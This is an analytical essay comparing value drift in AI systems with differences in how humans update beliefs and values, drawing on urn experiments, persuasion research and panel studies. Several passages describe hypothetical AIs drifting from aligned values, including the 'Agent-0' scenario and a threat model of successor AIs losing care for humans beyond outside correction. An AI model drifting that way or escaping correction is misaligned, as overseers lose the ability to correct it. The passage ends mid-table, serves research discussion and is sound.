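# Value drift between AIs and humans compared with value drift among humans who learn differently

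## The question and the terms it needs

Value drift is change over time in what an agent cares about. People's values change constantly as they convert, lose interest in old causes, and become more or less forgiving. They also pass values on to their children, who then alter them. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, worry about the same process in machines because a system that starts with values its makers approve of may not keep them if it keeps learning. But people's values also drift away from one another's, and it is unclear whether an AI's values drifting away from ours would be anything new.

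Suppose a nurse named Ana and an AI system agree today on every moral question anyone has asked them. Both accept, for instance, that a parent may favour her own child over a stranger's, and that the suffering of pigs matters, but not much. They then learn from the same news, books and arguments for twenty years, and end up disagreeing. The AI now gives a stranger's child, and even a pig, nearly as much weight as one's own child. Ana gives the suffering of pigs slightly more weight than she did, and is more convinced that family comes first.

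The worry is that we should expect this outcome. Ana and the AI began with the same beliefs and values but learned differently from what they encountered, so they could move a little further apart each year. The worry comes partly from *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, by the AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2026). He argues that a model that learns by imitating people copies what they say, and then its internal numbers stop changing, whereas a person who studies a subject for months changes her brain as she goes. Byrnes is writing about new knowledge (his test case is a model that has never encountered linear algebra), and applying his argument to values also requires assuming that people's values change through the same sort of learning.

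The reply puts a second person in the AI's place. Ben, a colleague of Ana's, also agrees with her on everything today, reads the same books for twenty years, and ends up disagreeing with her. He too responded to evidence and argument differently from Ana. How much people differ in this respect has to be measured, but there is no single human way of learning for the AI to match. The economist Robin Hanson (2025) makes a broader version of this reply in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a response to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares which argues that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it is powerful. Hanson objects that the argument applies equally to any descendants changed by training or selection, including human ones, so anyone who accepts it as a case against AIs should also accept it as a case against our great-grandchildren.

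The AI in the example is somewhat ahead of present systems. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how a developer usually trains a model, freezes its weights (the internal numbers that determine its answers), tests it and releases it, after which the model learns nothing lasting from its users. A chatbot that recalls a user's name is looking it up in stored text. This is an in-context update, in which text given to the model changes its answers, whereas a weight update changes the model itself. Continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, would merge training and use. In the Oxford piece's January 2026 assessment, continual learning had not yet arrived at scale for the most advanced models.

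The nearest real counterparts to Ana's AI are a system with a long written memory and a line of successive versions that a company retrains. In the second case, the company chooses the training data, so its choices become part of how "the AI" learns. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, illustrates the memory case with an imagined "Agent-0", whose memory lets it research new topics for months. Sometimes it thinks about moral philosophy and decides to revise its values. At other times it notices that its attitude to something, such as democracy, has shifted, and it cannot tell why. The story is a scenario rather than a forecast. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal think the general hypothesis behind it, that initially aligned systems drift into misalignment after enough modifications, is probably false of current language-model agents.

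### Beliefs, values and rules

A belief is something an agent takes to be true, such as the claim that pigs feel pain. A value is something the agent cares about, such as pigs not suffering, together with how much it matters to the agent relative to other things. An AI "cares about" something, as the phrase is used here, if its choices favour that thing across many situations, whether or not it has feelings.

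Most moral opinions mix beliefs about facts with values, so it is easy to mistake a disagreement about facts for one about values. Suppose Ana and Ben each think it 50% likely that fish feel pain, and each intends to stop eating fish if that probability passes 80%. Three independent studies then appear, each with a result that is twice as likely if fish feel pain as if they don't. Ana changes her probability by exactly the amount that the laws of probability require, which is called Bayesian updating. Her odds double three times, from 1:1 to 8:1, or about 89%, and she gives up fish. Ben changes the logarithm of his odds by half as much as Ana after each study. He ends at about 2.8:1, or 74%, and keeps eating fish. An onlooker might conclude that Ben cares less about animals, although he and Ana care equally and have the same threshold.

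An agent's values can be thought of as a mapping from what might be true to what would be worth doing if it were. Learning new facts can change what the agent thinks is worth doing without changing the mapping. Value drift in the strict sense is a change in the mapping itself, as when Ana, with no new information about pigs or children, comes to care more about her own child relative to everyone else's. Real cases are often hard to classify because an argument can change both the agent's beliefs about the facts and the mapping at once.

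An update rule is the way an agent turns a new experience, piece of evidence or argument into a change in its beliefs or values. The rule can be implicit and messy, as Ana's is, which includes her trust in certain friends and her tendency to forget what she read when tired. If *s* is an agent's present beliefs and values and *e* is its next experience, the rule *U* gives its next state, *s′ = U(s, e)*. The agent applies this rule repeatedly over a lifetime of learning. The value gap is the distance between what two agents care about at a given time. Drift is change in one agent over time, so two agents can drift a long way in the same direction without a gap opening between them.

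Measuring the distance between two sets of values requires a scale, and any scale involves choices. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) studies language models playing characters with assigned values in repeated conversations. It places each character on a five-point scale and defines drift as the shift between its position in the first two conversations and its position over the whole history. This definition is workable, but it measures the character's drift rather than the underlying model's, and the result depends on which values the scale covers. Researchers must also choose between measuring stated values and measuring behaviour. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), an account of experiments on models that read large amounts of text, reports that a model can deny any change in its stated position while making different choices. People do this as well. A gap in questionnaire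 answers and a gap in behaviour are therefore separate measurements, and either can grow while the other stays the same.

### Where a gap can come from

Two agents can end up with different values because they started with different values (the initial *s*), had different experiences (the sequence of *e*), or responded differently to the same experiences (*U*). A Quaker and a career soldier who argue about war probably differed at the start. Twins have different experiences if one of them spends ten years in a war zone. We stipulated that Ana and Ben differ only in their rules, and this is the cause that matters for the comparison between AIs and people.

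Much of the literature on AI risk is about the values an AI starts with rather than how they drift. In Hanson's paraphrase, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or sucralose, and that developers likewise can't tell from training what an AI will want in new circumstances. An AI that shows an odd preference in new circumstances need not have drifted. It may have had the preference from the start, without any earlier question revealing it. This complicates the opening case, because Ana and the AI could agree on every question asked so far and still differ on others. When they disagree in year twelve, an observer may be unable to tell whether the AI's values changed or whether the two had always differed on a question that hadn't come up before. The same is true of Ana and Ben, although two people who share a species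 and a culture presumably have fewer such hidden differences.

Rules and experiences are also hard to separate outside a thought experiment. Someone who changes her mind readily may enjoy the company of people who argue with her, and so hear more arguments. Those experiences then widen the gap that began with her rule. The person and the AI may also influence each other. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that assistants can shift their users' values through repeated use. A clean test would give both learners identical material and keep them from talking to each other. That is feasible for an afternoon in a laboratory but rarely for much longer, so evidence about decades of learning always reflects some mixture of the three causes.

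### When drift is an improvement

The definition of value drift covers good changes as well as bad ones. Many societies once thought slavery just and now find it abhorrent, a large drift that hardly anyone wants undone. *Value drift threat models* uses this example to discuss how an AI might respond if it noticed its own values changing. The AI might stop the change, or it might regard the change as correct moral reasoning, as people do with the change over slavery. It might also see the change clearly but be unable to stop it, like an addict trying to quit.

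Some writers use the term only for unwelcome changes. A commenter on the same essay describes drift as extending values to strange situations on a basis that the agent's current values would not endorse. The wider usage covers change whether or not anyone would approve of it, which has the advantage of letting people establish that drift took place before they argue about whether it was good.

Whether a change is an improvement by the agent's own values depends on whether the agent judges it with the values it held before the change or after. An agent judging afterwards will approve of nearly every change, because it is using its new values. Even a successfully brainwashed person would approve of the result. Judging beforehand is stricter, perhaps too strict. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some experiences change a person's values substantially, and the standard example is becoming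 a parent. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* draws on her work to warn that an assistant that anchors people to their present values may keep them from experiences that would have helped them grow. It also cites Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a rational chooser should weigh the values of their past, present and expected future selves together, which leaves open how much weight each self gets.

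We can also judge a change in values by how it came about. In *The Value Change Problem*, Nora Ammann starts from the premise that human values are malleable and separates legitimate from illegitimate changes. On this view, AI systems can do wrong by causing illegitimate changes in people or by preventing legitimate ones. A plausible test of legitimacy is how far the person steered the change herself. A change that came from reading both sides and thinking it over would pass, while one caused by a feed designed to wear her down would not. Observers apply such tests with considerable favouritism. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, illustrates this with a mock conjugation: "I was enculturated, you got indoctrinated, he got brainwashed."

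Comparing AIs with people risks the same favouritism. If Ben's new opinions count as growth and the AI's identical opinions count as malfunction, the result is fixed before the comparison begins. A fair comparison must treat reflection, meaning an agent's examination and revision of its own values, the same way in both.

### Four ways the AI case might differ

Everyone in this dispute can accept that the values of AIs and humans would drift apart to some extent. They disagree about whether this drift differs from ordinary drift among humans. It might differ in kind, degree, speed, or how much others correct it.

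A difference in kind would mean that the AI's update rule lacks something that practically every human rule contains, or contains something that no human rule does. One candidate is Approval Reward, which Byrnes proposes is an innate human drive to be approved of by others, real or imagined. He thinks this drive largely determines which of their own desires people endorse. He expects AI agents that learn mainly by trial and reward to lack it unless programmers deliberately build it in. But language models learn by imitating people and show, to some extent, the behaviour he associates with the drive, so the answer may vary with the type of AI. Byrnes also allows that some sociopaths may lack the drive. If they do, an update rule without it is at the edge of the human range, not outside it.

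Even if the AI's rule has the same ingredients as human ones, it could be more or less easily moved. The distance between where Ana and the AI end up should be judged against the distances between people, such as Ana and Ben, or Ana and a thousand others. If the gap between person and AI falls in the middle of the gaps between pairs of people, the worry loses most of its force on this point. If it exceeds nearly all of them, the reply loses most of its force instead. Hanson doesn't expect a large difference, because he thinks human culture makes people quite pliable too.

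How fast values drift depends on how time is measured. In the discussion under *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, one participant grants that value drift is not specific to AI but says AI makes it urgent because all change is much faster with AIs. Hanson doubts that clock time is the right measure and would count change relative to how fast the creatures involved experience events. An AI that reads in a week what Ana reads in ten years could drift as much per book as she does and five hundred times as much per year. Drift per book seems the better measure for judging whether the AI's rule is strange, but drift per year matters to the people who must live beside it, because they notice and object in calendar time.

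The remaining candidate is social correction, which is any process by which other people's reactions, arguments or rules pull a person's values or conduct back towards theirs. It can keep a gap small even between learners who learn by very different rules. Ana and Ben work on the same ward, and if Ben starts to think that difficult patients deserve less care, he will soon hear objections. An AI may have nobody in that position, or it may have a developer with far stronger tools than a colleague's disapproval. One of Hanson's doubts about Yudkowsky and Soares concerns their assumption that all influence on an AI must come early. He thinks there might be a long period in which people can react to its behaviour and reward it. In the story of Agent-0, the developers react repeatedly, but each correction works a little less well than the last.

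### What "worse" could mean

Someone who asks whether drift between AIs and people is worse than drift among people may have any of three things in mind.

The simplest is a larger gap, but a gap between individuals can behave differently from a gap between populations. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* found that few individual characters drifted, yet the mix of values in the simulated population moved systematically away from the intended one. Small shifts add up when they are in the same direction, instead of partly cancelling out as scattered shifts do. Many copies of one AI would be more likely to shift together than the same number of separate people.

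A small difference in values can do more harm than a large one. Ben could become a monk and give up nearly everything Ana lives for without harming her. If he instead kept every value they share except the belief that patients must consent to treatment, that one change could make him dangerous. Harm depends on which value changed and how much power the agent has to act on it. What counts as harm also depends on whose values set the standard. If present human values need improvement, some of what now looks like harm may be our disagreement with a better view.

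Finally, a gap can be harder to reverse. The Oxford piece contrasts a model that retrieves a harmful document, which someone can delete, with a model that has absorbed a harmful pattern into its weights, which nobody yet knows how to remove reliably. But a developer who has kept the old weights can restore them, whereas there is no earlier copy of Ben. That remedy works only while the developer is still in charge. *Value drift threat models* describes a chain of AIs that build their own successors and lose their care for humans in the process, until the system is so powerful that nothing outside it can reliably correct it.

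An AI's drift can be better than a human's in one of these senses and worse in another. One AI might drift less than most people, including Ben, over the same reading, yet hold enough power that its one small change does more damage than all of his. Another might drift further than any human but return to its old values the same day, when an engineer reloads last month's weights.

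## How differently people respond to the same evidence

The reply to the worry about Ana's AI rests on the claim that two people can see the same evidence and end up with different views because they respond to it differently. Everyday disagreement can't establish this, because people rarely start from the same opinions or read the same things, so psychologists and economists have built experiments that control both. The cleanest ones use urns of coloured balls. People's values don't depend on what an urn contains, so these experiments test only the part of an update rule that handles beliefs about facts.

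### Recovering a person's rule from an urn

Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele (2018), in *Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait*, gave 297 students in Denmark three short tests, on visual patterns, anagrams and mental arithmetic. After each test, the students stated the probability that they had scored in the top half of a group of eight, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers. A computer then drew a ball from a virtual urn, which held seven black balls and three red ones if the student was in the top half, and seven red and three black otherwise. The student saw the ball and stated a new probability. They did this six times per test, making 18 updates in total.

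The students knew what was in both urns, so the laws of probability fix how much each ball should count. A black ball is 7/3 times as likely if the student is in the top half, so it should multiply the odds by 7/3. A student who starts at 50% should go to 70% after one black ball and to about 84% after two, and a red ball should cancel a black one. To find out what people do instead, researchers fit their answers to a slightly looser version of Bayes's rule:

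*new log odds = δ × (old log odds) ± β × log(7/3)*

The sign is plus for a black ball and minus for a red one. A perfect Bayesian has δ = 1 and β = 1. β measures responsiveness, and a value below 1 is conservatism. Ben, who changed the logarithm of his odds half as much as Ana after each study of fish, has a β of 0.5. If β differs between good and bad news, the person updates asymmetrically. If δ is below 1, the person's earlier opinion counts for less than it should.

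That makes Ben a little more responsive than the average Danish student. Among students who never moved in the wrong direction during a test, β averaged about 0.4 for both good and bad news, so a black ball took someone from 50% to about 58% instead of 70%. About a quarter of all updates were zero, and about a tenth went the wrong way. Wrong-way updates were roughly twice as common after bad news, when a student saw a red ball and became more confident.

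Buser and colleagues compared each student's update with the average for students who had the same prior belief and saw the same colour. Students who were conservative after the anagrams, meaning that they updated less than others, tended to be conservative after the other two tests too, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.37. Those correlations are modest, and all three tests took place in one session of about 70 minutes, so they don't show that anyone stays conservative for years. Asymmetry mostly did not carry over, since students who favoured good news on one test were hardly more likely than others to favour it on the next.

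These differences affected students' final beliefs. The colours of the balls alone accounted for 46% of the variation in those beliefs, and adding each student's conservatism and asymmetry raised this to 67%. The researchers calculated both from the same updates that produced the final beliefs, so the extra 21 points show how much of the disagreement came from different responses, not how well an earlier test could have predicted it. Some of the 21 points also come from asymmetry, which was not a stable trait. Among students who saw five balls of one colour and one of the other, those who were one standard deviation more conservative finished about 10 percentage points closer to where they had started.

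Pride seems to explain some of the students' results, since they were judging their own abilities and the same student was more conservative about skills that mattered in their own field. But people also differ when pride is not involved. The experiment in *Belief updating* used urns unrelated to the participants, with only money at stake. Average behaviour was close to Bayesian, yet individuals differed substantially. A near-Bayesian average doesn't show that most people are Bayesian, because people who update too much can cancel out people who update too little.

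Estimates of the average vary too. In *How much do we learn?*, Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025) measure conservatism as the share of evidence a person seems not to have noticed. Their participants behaved as if they had missed 28% of the signals and misread 19% of those that contradicted their prior beliefs. In a working paper eight years earlier, *Signal perception and belief updating*, the same team estimated these shares at 65% and 17%. With estimates this far apart, it would be unwise to treat any one number as the human level of conservatism.

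### Sorting people into rules

The weights β and δ can take any value, which suits the idea that people vary along a continuous scale. People may instead use a few distinct rules. El-Gamal and Grether (1995), in *Are People Bayesian?*, tested this with 257 students from four colleges in and around Los Angeles. The experimenters filled bingo cage A with four balls marked N and two marked G, and bingo cage B with three of each. They announced the probability that they would use cage A (one third, one half or two thirds), secretly picked a cage using that probability, and drew six balls from it, putting each one back before the next draw. The students then guessed which cage the balls came from.

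Suppose the announced chance of cage A is one third and four of the six balls drawn are marked N. The draws favour A by about 1.4 to 1, but the announced chance favours B by 2 to 1, so B is still more likely and a Bayesian answers B. Someone who looks only at the draws answers A, because four Ns and two Gs match the contents of cage A exactly. Someone who gives the announced chance too much weight needs even more Ns than the Bayesian does before switching to A. Each way of answering can be described by three cutoffs for the number of Ns, one for each announced chance, and there are 512 possible sets of cutoffs.

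El-Gamal and Grether assumed that each student used one set of cutoffs but sometimes answered at random. They searched for the rules that best fitted all 4,520 answers, with a penalty for each added rule to keep the search from giving every student a separate one. The best result used two rules, with 162 students assigned to Bayes's rule and 95 to the rule that ignores the announced chance. When the researchers allowed a third rule, 44 students were assigned to a conservative one, leaving 120 and 93 in the other two groups, but the improvement in fit was slightly smaller than the added penalty. A single rule with random errors did clearly worse than two.

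The method sorts people only roughly. Even with two rules, the model treats students as answering at random about 30% of the time, and the method misclassified around 15% of Bayesians in simulations with a similar number of answers per person. Still, people who ignore the announced chance and people who give it too much weight depart from Bayes's rule in opposite directions, so no single correction would work for both groups.

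*Part-Time Bayesians* dropped the assumption that each person uses one rule. Its 268 students in Cologne faced three urns with different mixtures of black and white balls. The computer chose an urn at random and drew two balls from it without putting the first one back, and the students bet on the colour of each. The second bet shows which rule a student is using, because the first ball affects the odds for the second in two opposite ways. A black ball suggests that the urn started with many black balls, but drawing it leaves one fewer inside.

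Drawing a black ball makes it more likely that the urn is one with many black balls, but it also leaves one fewer black ball to draw. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the urn. With four balls per urn, the chance that the next ball is also black is 4/9, so a Bayesian bets on white. With six, the chance is 26/45, so a Bayesian bets on black. Students who follow other rules ignore the urn's size. Those who repeat a winning bet and change a losing one always bet on the colour just drawn. Those who act from inertia repeat their first bet whatever the result. Those who never revise the chances of the three urns consider only the missing ball, so they always bet against the colour just drawn. Sixty rounds are enough to tell these rules apart.

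About 49% of the students mostly followed Bayes's rule, 28% mostly repeated wins and changed after losses, 17% mostly acted from inertia, and 6% mostly did not update. The classification is least certain for the two smallest groups, because students in the inertia group departed from their supposed rule in about 42% of their bets, close to the 50% expected by chance.

When the researchers let each student change rules from round to round, the types became even less distinct. Students classed as Bayesian used Bayes's rule in only about 65% of rounds, and in most of the others they followed the colour that had just won. A real person's update rule *U* may therefore be a mixture of simpler rules, in proportions that differ from person to person. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024), in *Belief Bias Identification*, tested for several biases in one experiment and found all of them, some of which tended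 to occur together in the same people. Optimism or pessimism, and mistaken ideas about streaks, were among the most important.

### Advice of unknown reliability

Outside the laboratory, people are rarely told how reliable their evidence is, such as how often newspaper articles on animal minds are right. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) came closer to this situation by using advice from an AI. (A "DGP" is a data-generating process, here the process that produces the advice.) In the study, 377 Americans saw 160 photographs of faces and estimated how likely it was that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then gave its opinion, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. Half of them learned how accurate the AI was, but this made little difference to how they updated.

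The more confident participants were in a belief, the further they moved when the AI contradicted it. Nearly all of them showed this pattern, which Bayes's rule does not predict. People who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less, and at 2.5% on average, raised it to about 32% when the AI disagreed. A Bayesian who used the accuracy figures given to half of the participants, and treated the AI's mistakes as unrelated to their own, would have raised it to less than 7%. People who started just under 50% moved up by only about 8 points, while the same Bayesian would have moved up by more than 20. If people share a rule for taking advice, it may therefore not be Bayesian.

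On average, people who were already fairly confident did not move at all when the AI agreed with them. But only 46.7% of individuals clearly showed a point beyond which agreement no longer moved them, and that point varied from person to person. As a result, only 44.3% passed all four of the study's tests. This figure is low partly because participants passed the other three tests unless their answers contradicted the pattern, but passed the test for this point only if their answers positively showed it, which is harder with noisy data. Every participant, though, moved towards the advice on average.

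### Persuasion in parallel

The strongest evidence that people respond alike comes from politics, where one might expect them to differ most. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Alexander Coppock (2019) draws on many randomised experiments to argue that persuasive information moves people in the same direction and by about the same amount, whatever they believed before. In a typical experiment, researchers give a random half of the participants an argument to read and the rest nothing, then ask everyone for their opinion. The difference between the two halves is the effect of the argument.

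One of these experiments used a newspaper article of about 1,000 words in which Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, proposed a flat income tax of 14.5%. Coppock and two colleagues tested its effect on about 1,000 Americans online and on a sample of policy professionals. Among participants who read nothing, Democrats and Republicans differed on a seven-point scale by more than a point in the online sample and by closer to 2.5 points in the professional sample. In both samples, the article moved both parties towards the flat tax by between half a point and a full point, and left them about as far apart as before.

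Coppock distinguishes a strong and a weak form of his claim. The strong form is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone. He admits this is false, since large experiments find that some groups move more than others, but he thinks these differences rarely matter politically. The weak form is that backlash doesn't happen, meaning that the same information doesn't push one group towards a view and another away from it. None of his experiments found backlash, though other researchers have reported it and he accepts that it has probably occurred. The effects of information are small, typically about five percentage points, and only a third to a half of that remains after ten days.

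If the weak form is even roughly right, the reply can appeal to only some of the variety among people. Ben may move half as far as Ana, but large groups of people rarely move in the opposite direction from everyone else. An AI that responded to ordinary arguments by moving away from their conclusions would be unusual by human standards, however much people differ in how far they move.

Five other political scientists questioned the argument in a written discussion, *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023). They mostly agreed that backlash is uncommon, but doubted how closely the experiments resemble politics. Coppock deliberately sets aside group cues, in which people work out what to think from who else thinks it. John Sides and Eunji Kim suspected that most real political messages come with such cues. Participants in the experiments were also all given the same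 text to read, whereas people at home choose what to read. Andrew Little thought this could explain why opinions diverge in the country even though they move together in experiments.

Opinion polls show groups moving together on some issues and apart on others. Coppock cites surveys in which support for same-sex marriage rose between 2001 and 2017 in all 19 demographic groups tracked. On abortion, Democrats and Republicans held nearly identical average opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and have moved in opposite directions since. Neither trend isolates how people respond to evidence. On abortion, for example, the parties may have heard different arguments, and opponents of abortion may have joined the Republicans.

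Sides also raised the case of a message that moves Democrats two or three times as far as Republicans. Both groups would move in the same direction, but the distance between them would change, and he doubted that this should count as parallel. It should not count as parallel when comparing update rules, because two learners whose responsiveness differs threefold have importantly different rules, even if they always agree on which way the evidence points.

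### How both findings can hold

The urn experiments find large differences between people and the persuasion experiments find small ones, but they measure different things. The persuasion experiments compare groups. Each participant either reads the article or doesn't, so nobody can observe what that person's opinion would have been otherwise. Suppose an article raises support for a policy by five points among both Democrats and Republicans. Everyone could have moved five points, or a fifth of each party could have moved 25 points while the rest didn't move. It could also be that 15% of each party moved 40 points towards the policy, 5% moved 20 points away from it, and nobody else moved. The group averages are the same in all these cases. The Danish students also moved in the right direction as a group, even though a third of their individual updates were zero or backwards.

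Party membership may also be the wrong way to divide people up. If conservative updaters are as common among Democrats as among Republicans, comparing the parties won't reveal them. Comparing other groups sometimes does reveal a difference. Buser and colleagues found that women, on average, updated more conservatively than men about their test scores, although this result doesn't show how either group would respond to a newspaper article on tax.

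People can also move in the same direction by different amounts. The studies of fish moved Ana and Ben the same way, but only Ana gave up fish. A survey that recorded only direction would have found that they agreed. Large groups can differ in this way over many years. Support for same-sex marriage grew by 30 points among Democrats and by 19 among Republicans, so the gap between the parties widened by 11 points. Whether such differences keep growing or disappear as evidence accumulates depends on what kind of differences they are.

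The two bodies of evidence are therefore compatible, and together they support a narrower claim than the reply's opening one. People mostly agree on which direction a piece of evidence should shift their beliefs, but they differ, often considerably, in how much they shift them, and some don't update by the same rule from one minute to the next.

### Mistakes around one correct rule

Someone who believes that all humans share a single rule might accept these differences but say they are only mistakes. On this view, people try to follow Bayes's rule but fall short because they are tired, distracted or bad at arithmetic. Ana and Ben would then have the same rule, and Ben would just be worse at following it. An AI that followed the rule perfectly would differ from them mainly in making no mistakes.

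Some of the evidence fits the idea that people know Bayes's rule but need a reason to concentrate. In the bingo experiment, some students could win ten dollars for a correct answer and others received a flat fee. The best fit classified 68% of the first group as following Bayes's rule, compared with 58% of the second, and the first group also answered at random less often. But in Cologne, when the reward for a winning bet rose from 18 to 30 cents, the mostly Bayesian students followed the rule in about 60% of rounds, down from about 70%. The researchers think the students paid more attention to bigger wins and losses and so reacted to them more.

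The mistakes also follow patterns. Two rules fitted the bingo answers better than one rule plus random error did, and a version of the Cologne analysis that replaced inertia and non-updating with guessing sorted people poorly. Danish students who updated conservatively on one test tended to do so on the next. These results are enough to reject the idea that everyone uses the same rule and occasionally slips. They don't show that the other rules are good, because a person can make the same mistake every time. For example, a student who ignores the announced chance of cage A leaves out information the experimenters gave them, and will pick the wrong cage more often as a result.

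Philosophers disagree about whether there is always one correct response to evidence. The uniqueness thesis holds that a given body of evidence makes at most one attitude towards a claim fully rational. Permissivists deny this and think that two people can share all their evidence, disagree, and both be rational.

In *Epistemic Permissiveness*, Roger White (2005) argued for uniqueness partly through a thought experiment. Suppose a juror decides that the evidence in a trial permits two equally rational beliefs, that the defendant is guilty and that he is innocent. She could study the evidence for a week and come to one of these beliefs, or take a pill that gives her one at random. If both beliefs are rational responses to the evidence, it is hard to say what the week of study adds, since she ends up with a permitted belief either way. Yet forming beliefs by pill seems absurd. White concludes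 that evidence can't be permissive in this way.

Miriam Schoenfield (2014) answers in *Permission to Believe* that people weigh evidence by their own standards, such as how much they prefer simple explanations or how readily they trust testimony. Part of having standards is thinking that they tend to lead you to the truth, so the juror has a good reason to refuse the pill, which might leave her with a belief that her standards count against. She can refuse it and still admit that another juror, with other standards, could rationally reach the opposite verdict. A defender of uniqueness will ask what entitles her to trust her own standards over the other juror's if both are rational. Schoenfield replies that nobody can assess standards from outside all standards, so no thinker could give a neutral defence of their own.

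Both sides can agree about the urns, because the experimenters supply all the numbers the calculation needs. Bayes's rule combines a prior belief with the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, but it doesn't supply those numbers. Coppock gives the example of a conspiracy theorist who sees film of a Moon rocket taking off and becomes more certain that the landings were faked, because he would expect NASA to broadcast such film to support the lie. Given certain starting assumptions, he is following Bayes's rule exactly. To call him irrational, a defender of uniqueness has to say that his assumptions are wrong, and needs a principle for identifying the right ones for everybody.

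Such a principle becomes harder to find as we move away from urns. Kovach and colleagues note that when people don't know how a source produces its advice, there is no unique Bayesian answer without further assumptions about how they think it works. The problem is harder still for values. During the discussion of Coppock's book, Little asked how anyone could apply Bayes's rule to an attitude, such as favouring a flat tax, which can't be true or false. The idea that human differences are mistakes is therefore less convincing for the kind of learning that might change what Ana cares about than it is for bingo cages.

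Even if White is right, an AI would have no human rule to match, because people fail to follow the one correct rule in various ways. An AI that followed it would drift away from nearly all of us, and could reasonably describe the gap as our error. If Schoenfield is right, several rules are acceptable and the AI's might be one of them, but she does not hold that every rule is. A permissivist could accept that Ana and Ben are both reasonable and still think an AI's response to the same evidence was unreasonable.

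## How far and how fast human values change

Researchers who study values compare people's current answers with the ones they gave earlier, because no rule gives the correct answer to a question such as how much someone should care about pigs. Experimenters do have such a rule when they ask people to guess about an urn, and can check the guesses against Bayes's rule. The main tool for studying values is the panel study, which asks the same people the same questions several times over months or years.

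### Telling lasting change from noise

Suppose a man tells an interviewer in 2008 that most people can be trusted, and in 2010 that they can't. He may have changed his mind for good, or one answer may have been a temporary departure from a settled view, perhaps because he had just been robbed or misheard the question. A third interview in 2012 helps distinguish these cases. If he changed his mind for good, his 2012 answer should resemble the one from 2010. If he has a settled view, his 2012 answer is as likely to match the first as the second.

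Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned this reasoning into a test of two models:

*Active updating: answer now = last answer + new influences*

*Settled dispositions: answer now = fixed disposition + temporary influences*

Under active updating, each influence on a person's answer carries over into the next one, whereas under settled dispositions it fades and the person returns to where they were. Kiley and Vaisey predicted people's third answers from their first two and estimated the share of the predictive weight on the second. A weight of 0.5 means that both earlier answers are equally informative, as expected under settled dispositions, and a weight near 1 means that change lasts. They did this for 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed panels of American adults three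 times over four years between 2006 and 2014.

For most of the measures, the weight was between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 of the 183 showed no evidence of updating. Of the 2,259 people who were asked three times whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of those changes had been temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. The true number is probably closer to 37, which is still under 2% of the sample, because if 37 people changed for good and half of the other 220 happened to repeat their new answer, the total would be 147.

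Kiley and Vaisey counted lasting change in less than 1% of their sample on most measures and in no more than 5% on any. If 1% to 2% of adults permanently change their view on a given question every two years, and different people change each time, 10% to 20% will have changed after twenty years. This weakens the reply to the worry about Ana's AI. Two adults who agree on everything today would still agree on most questions twenty years later, and an AI that kept revising its values would stand out in comparison.

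Some attitudes did change for good. All six questions about gay rights showed updating, during years when leading politicians were changing their public positions. National support for legal marijuana also rose, but individuals showed little lasting change, so the rise came mainly from younger people replacing older ones. Changes in political party were more likely to last than changes in ideology, perhaps because people register publicly with a party. On a few topics, including ideology and whether people can be trusted, all the evidence of updating came from people aged 30 or under.

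The strongest evidence of updating was for confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. But Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between two of the interviews, so people could have changed their answers without changing their values.

The method also can't distinguish a temporary change of mind from a mistake in answering, and both push the estimate towards 0.5. Because it tracks people's positions relative to one another, it misses change when everyone moves the same distance in the same direction. Four years may also be too short. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, points out that longer panels have found changes in attitudes after major life transitions. He proposes a model in which early experience has lasting effects but later change remains possible. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*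 says the field has converged on a similar view, that people sometimes make large shifts but most attitudes and values rarely change permanently in adulthood.

### Ten basic values

Attitudes to marijuana or presidents depend heavily on factual beliefs. The ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include security, achievement, benevolence and self-direction, are closer to what "value" means here. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with values that serve similar motives next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. For example, an employee whose boss asks her to do something objectionable can obey, which serves conformity and security, or refuse, which serves self-direction.

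Bardi, Lee and colleagues, in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, followed people in four studies and found that their values changed in line with this circle. When one value becomes more important to someone, its neighbours tend to become slightly more important too, and the opposing values less important. The researchers think this happens because a person who came to care more about both obedience and independence would keep running into the same internal conflict. In *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues found that the values of children and adolescents in several cultures tended to be incoherent before they changed. A comparison with AI systems could look for the same patterns.

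Researchers usually measure the stability of values by correlating people's scores on a value at one time with their scores later. A high correlation means that the people who cared most about security, for example, still care most about it, though the group's average score may have changed. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (2016) followed 270 young adults for eight years. The correlations averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four, while the group came to care less about achievement and more about power, tradition, security and the welfare of others. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid to late adolescence* reports lower correlations for teenagers over three years, from 0.30 for freedom of action to 0.56 for following rules.

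Converting correlations into distances makes them easier to picture. If the average and spread of scores stay the same, the typical distance between a person's earlier and later scores is √(1 − *r*) times the typical distance between two randomly chosen people, where *r* is the correlation between earlier and later scores.

| Group | Time between answers | Correlation | Distance from earlier self, as a share of distance between two people |
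|---|---|---|---|
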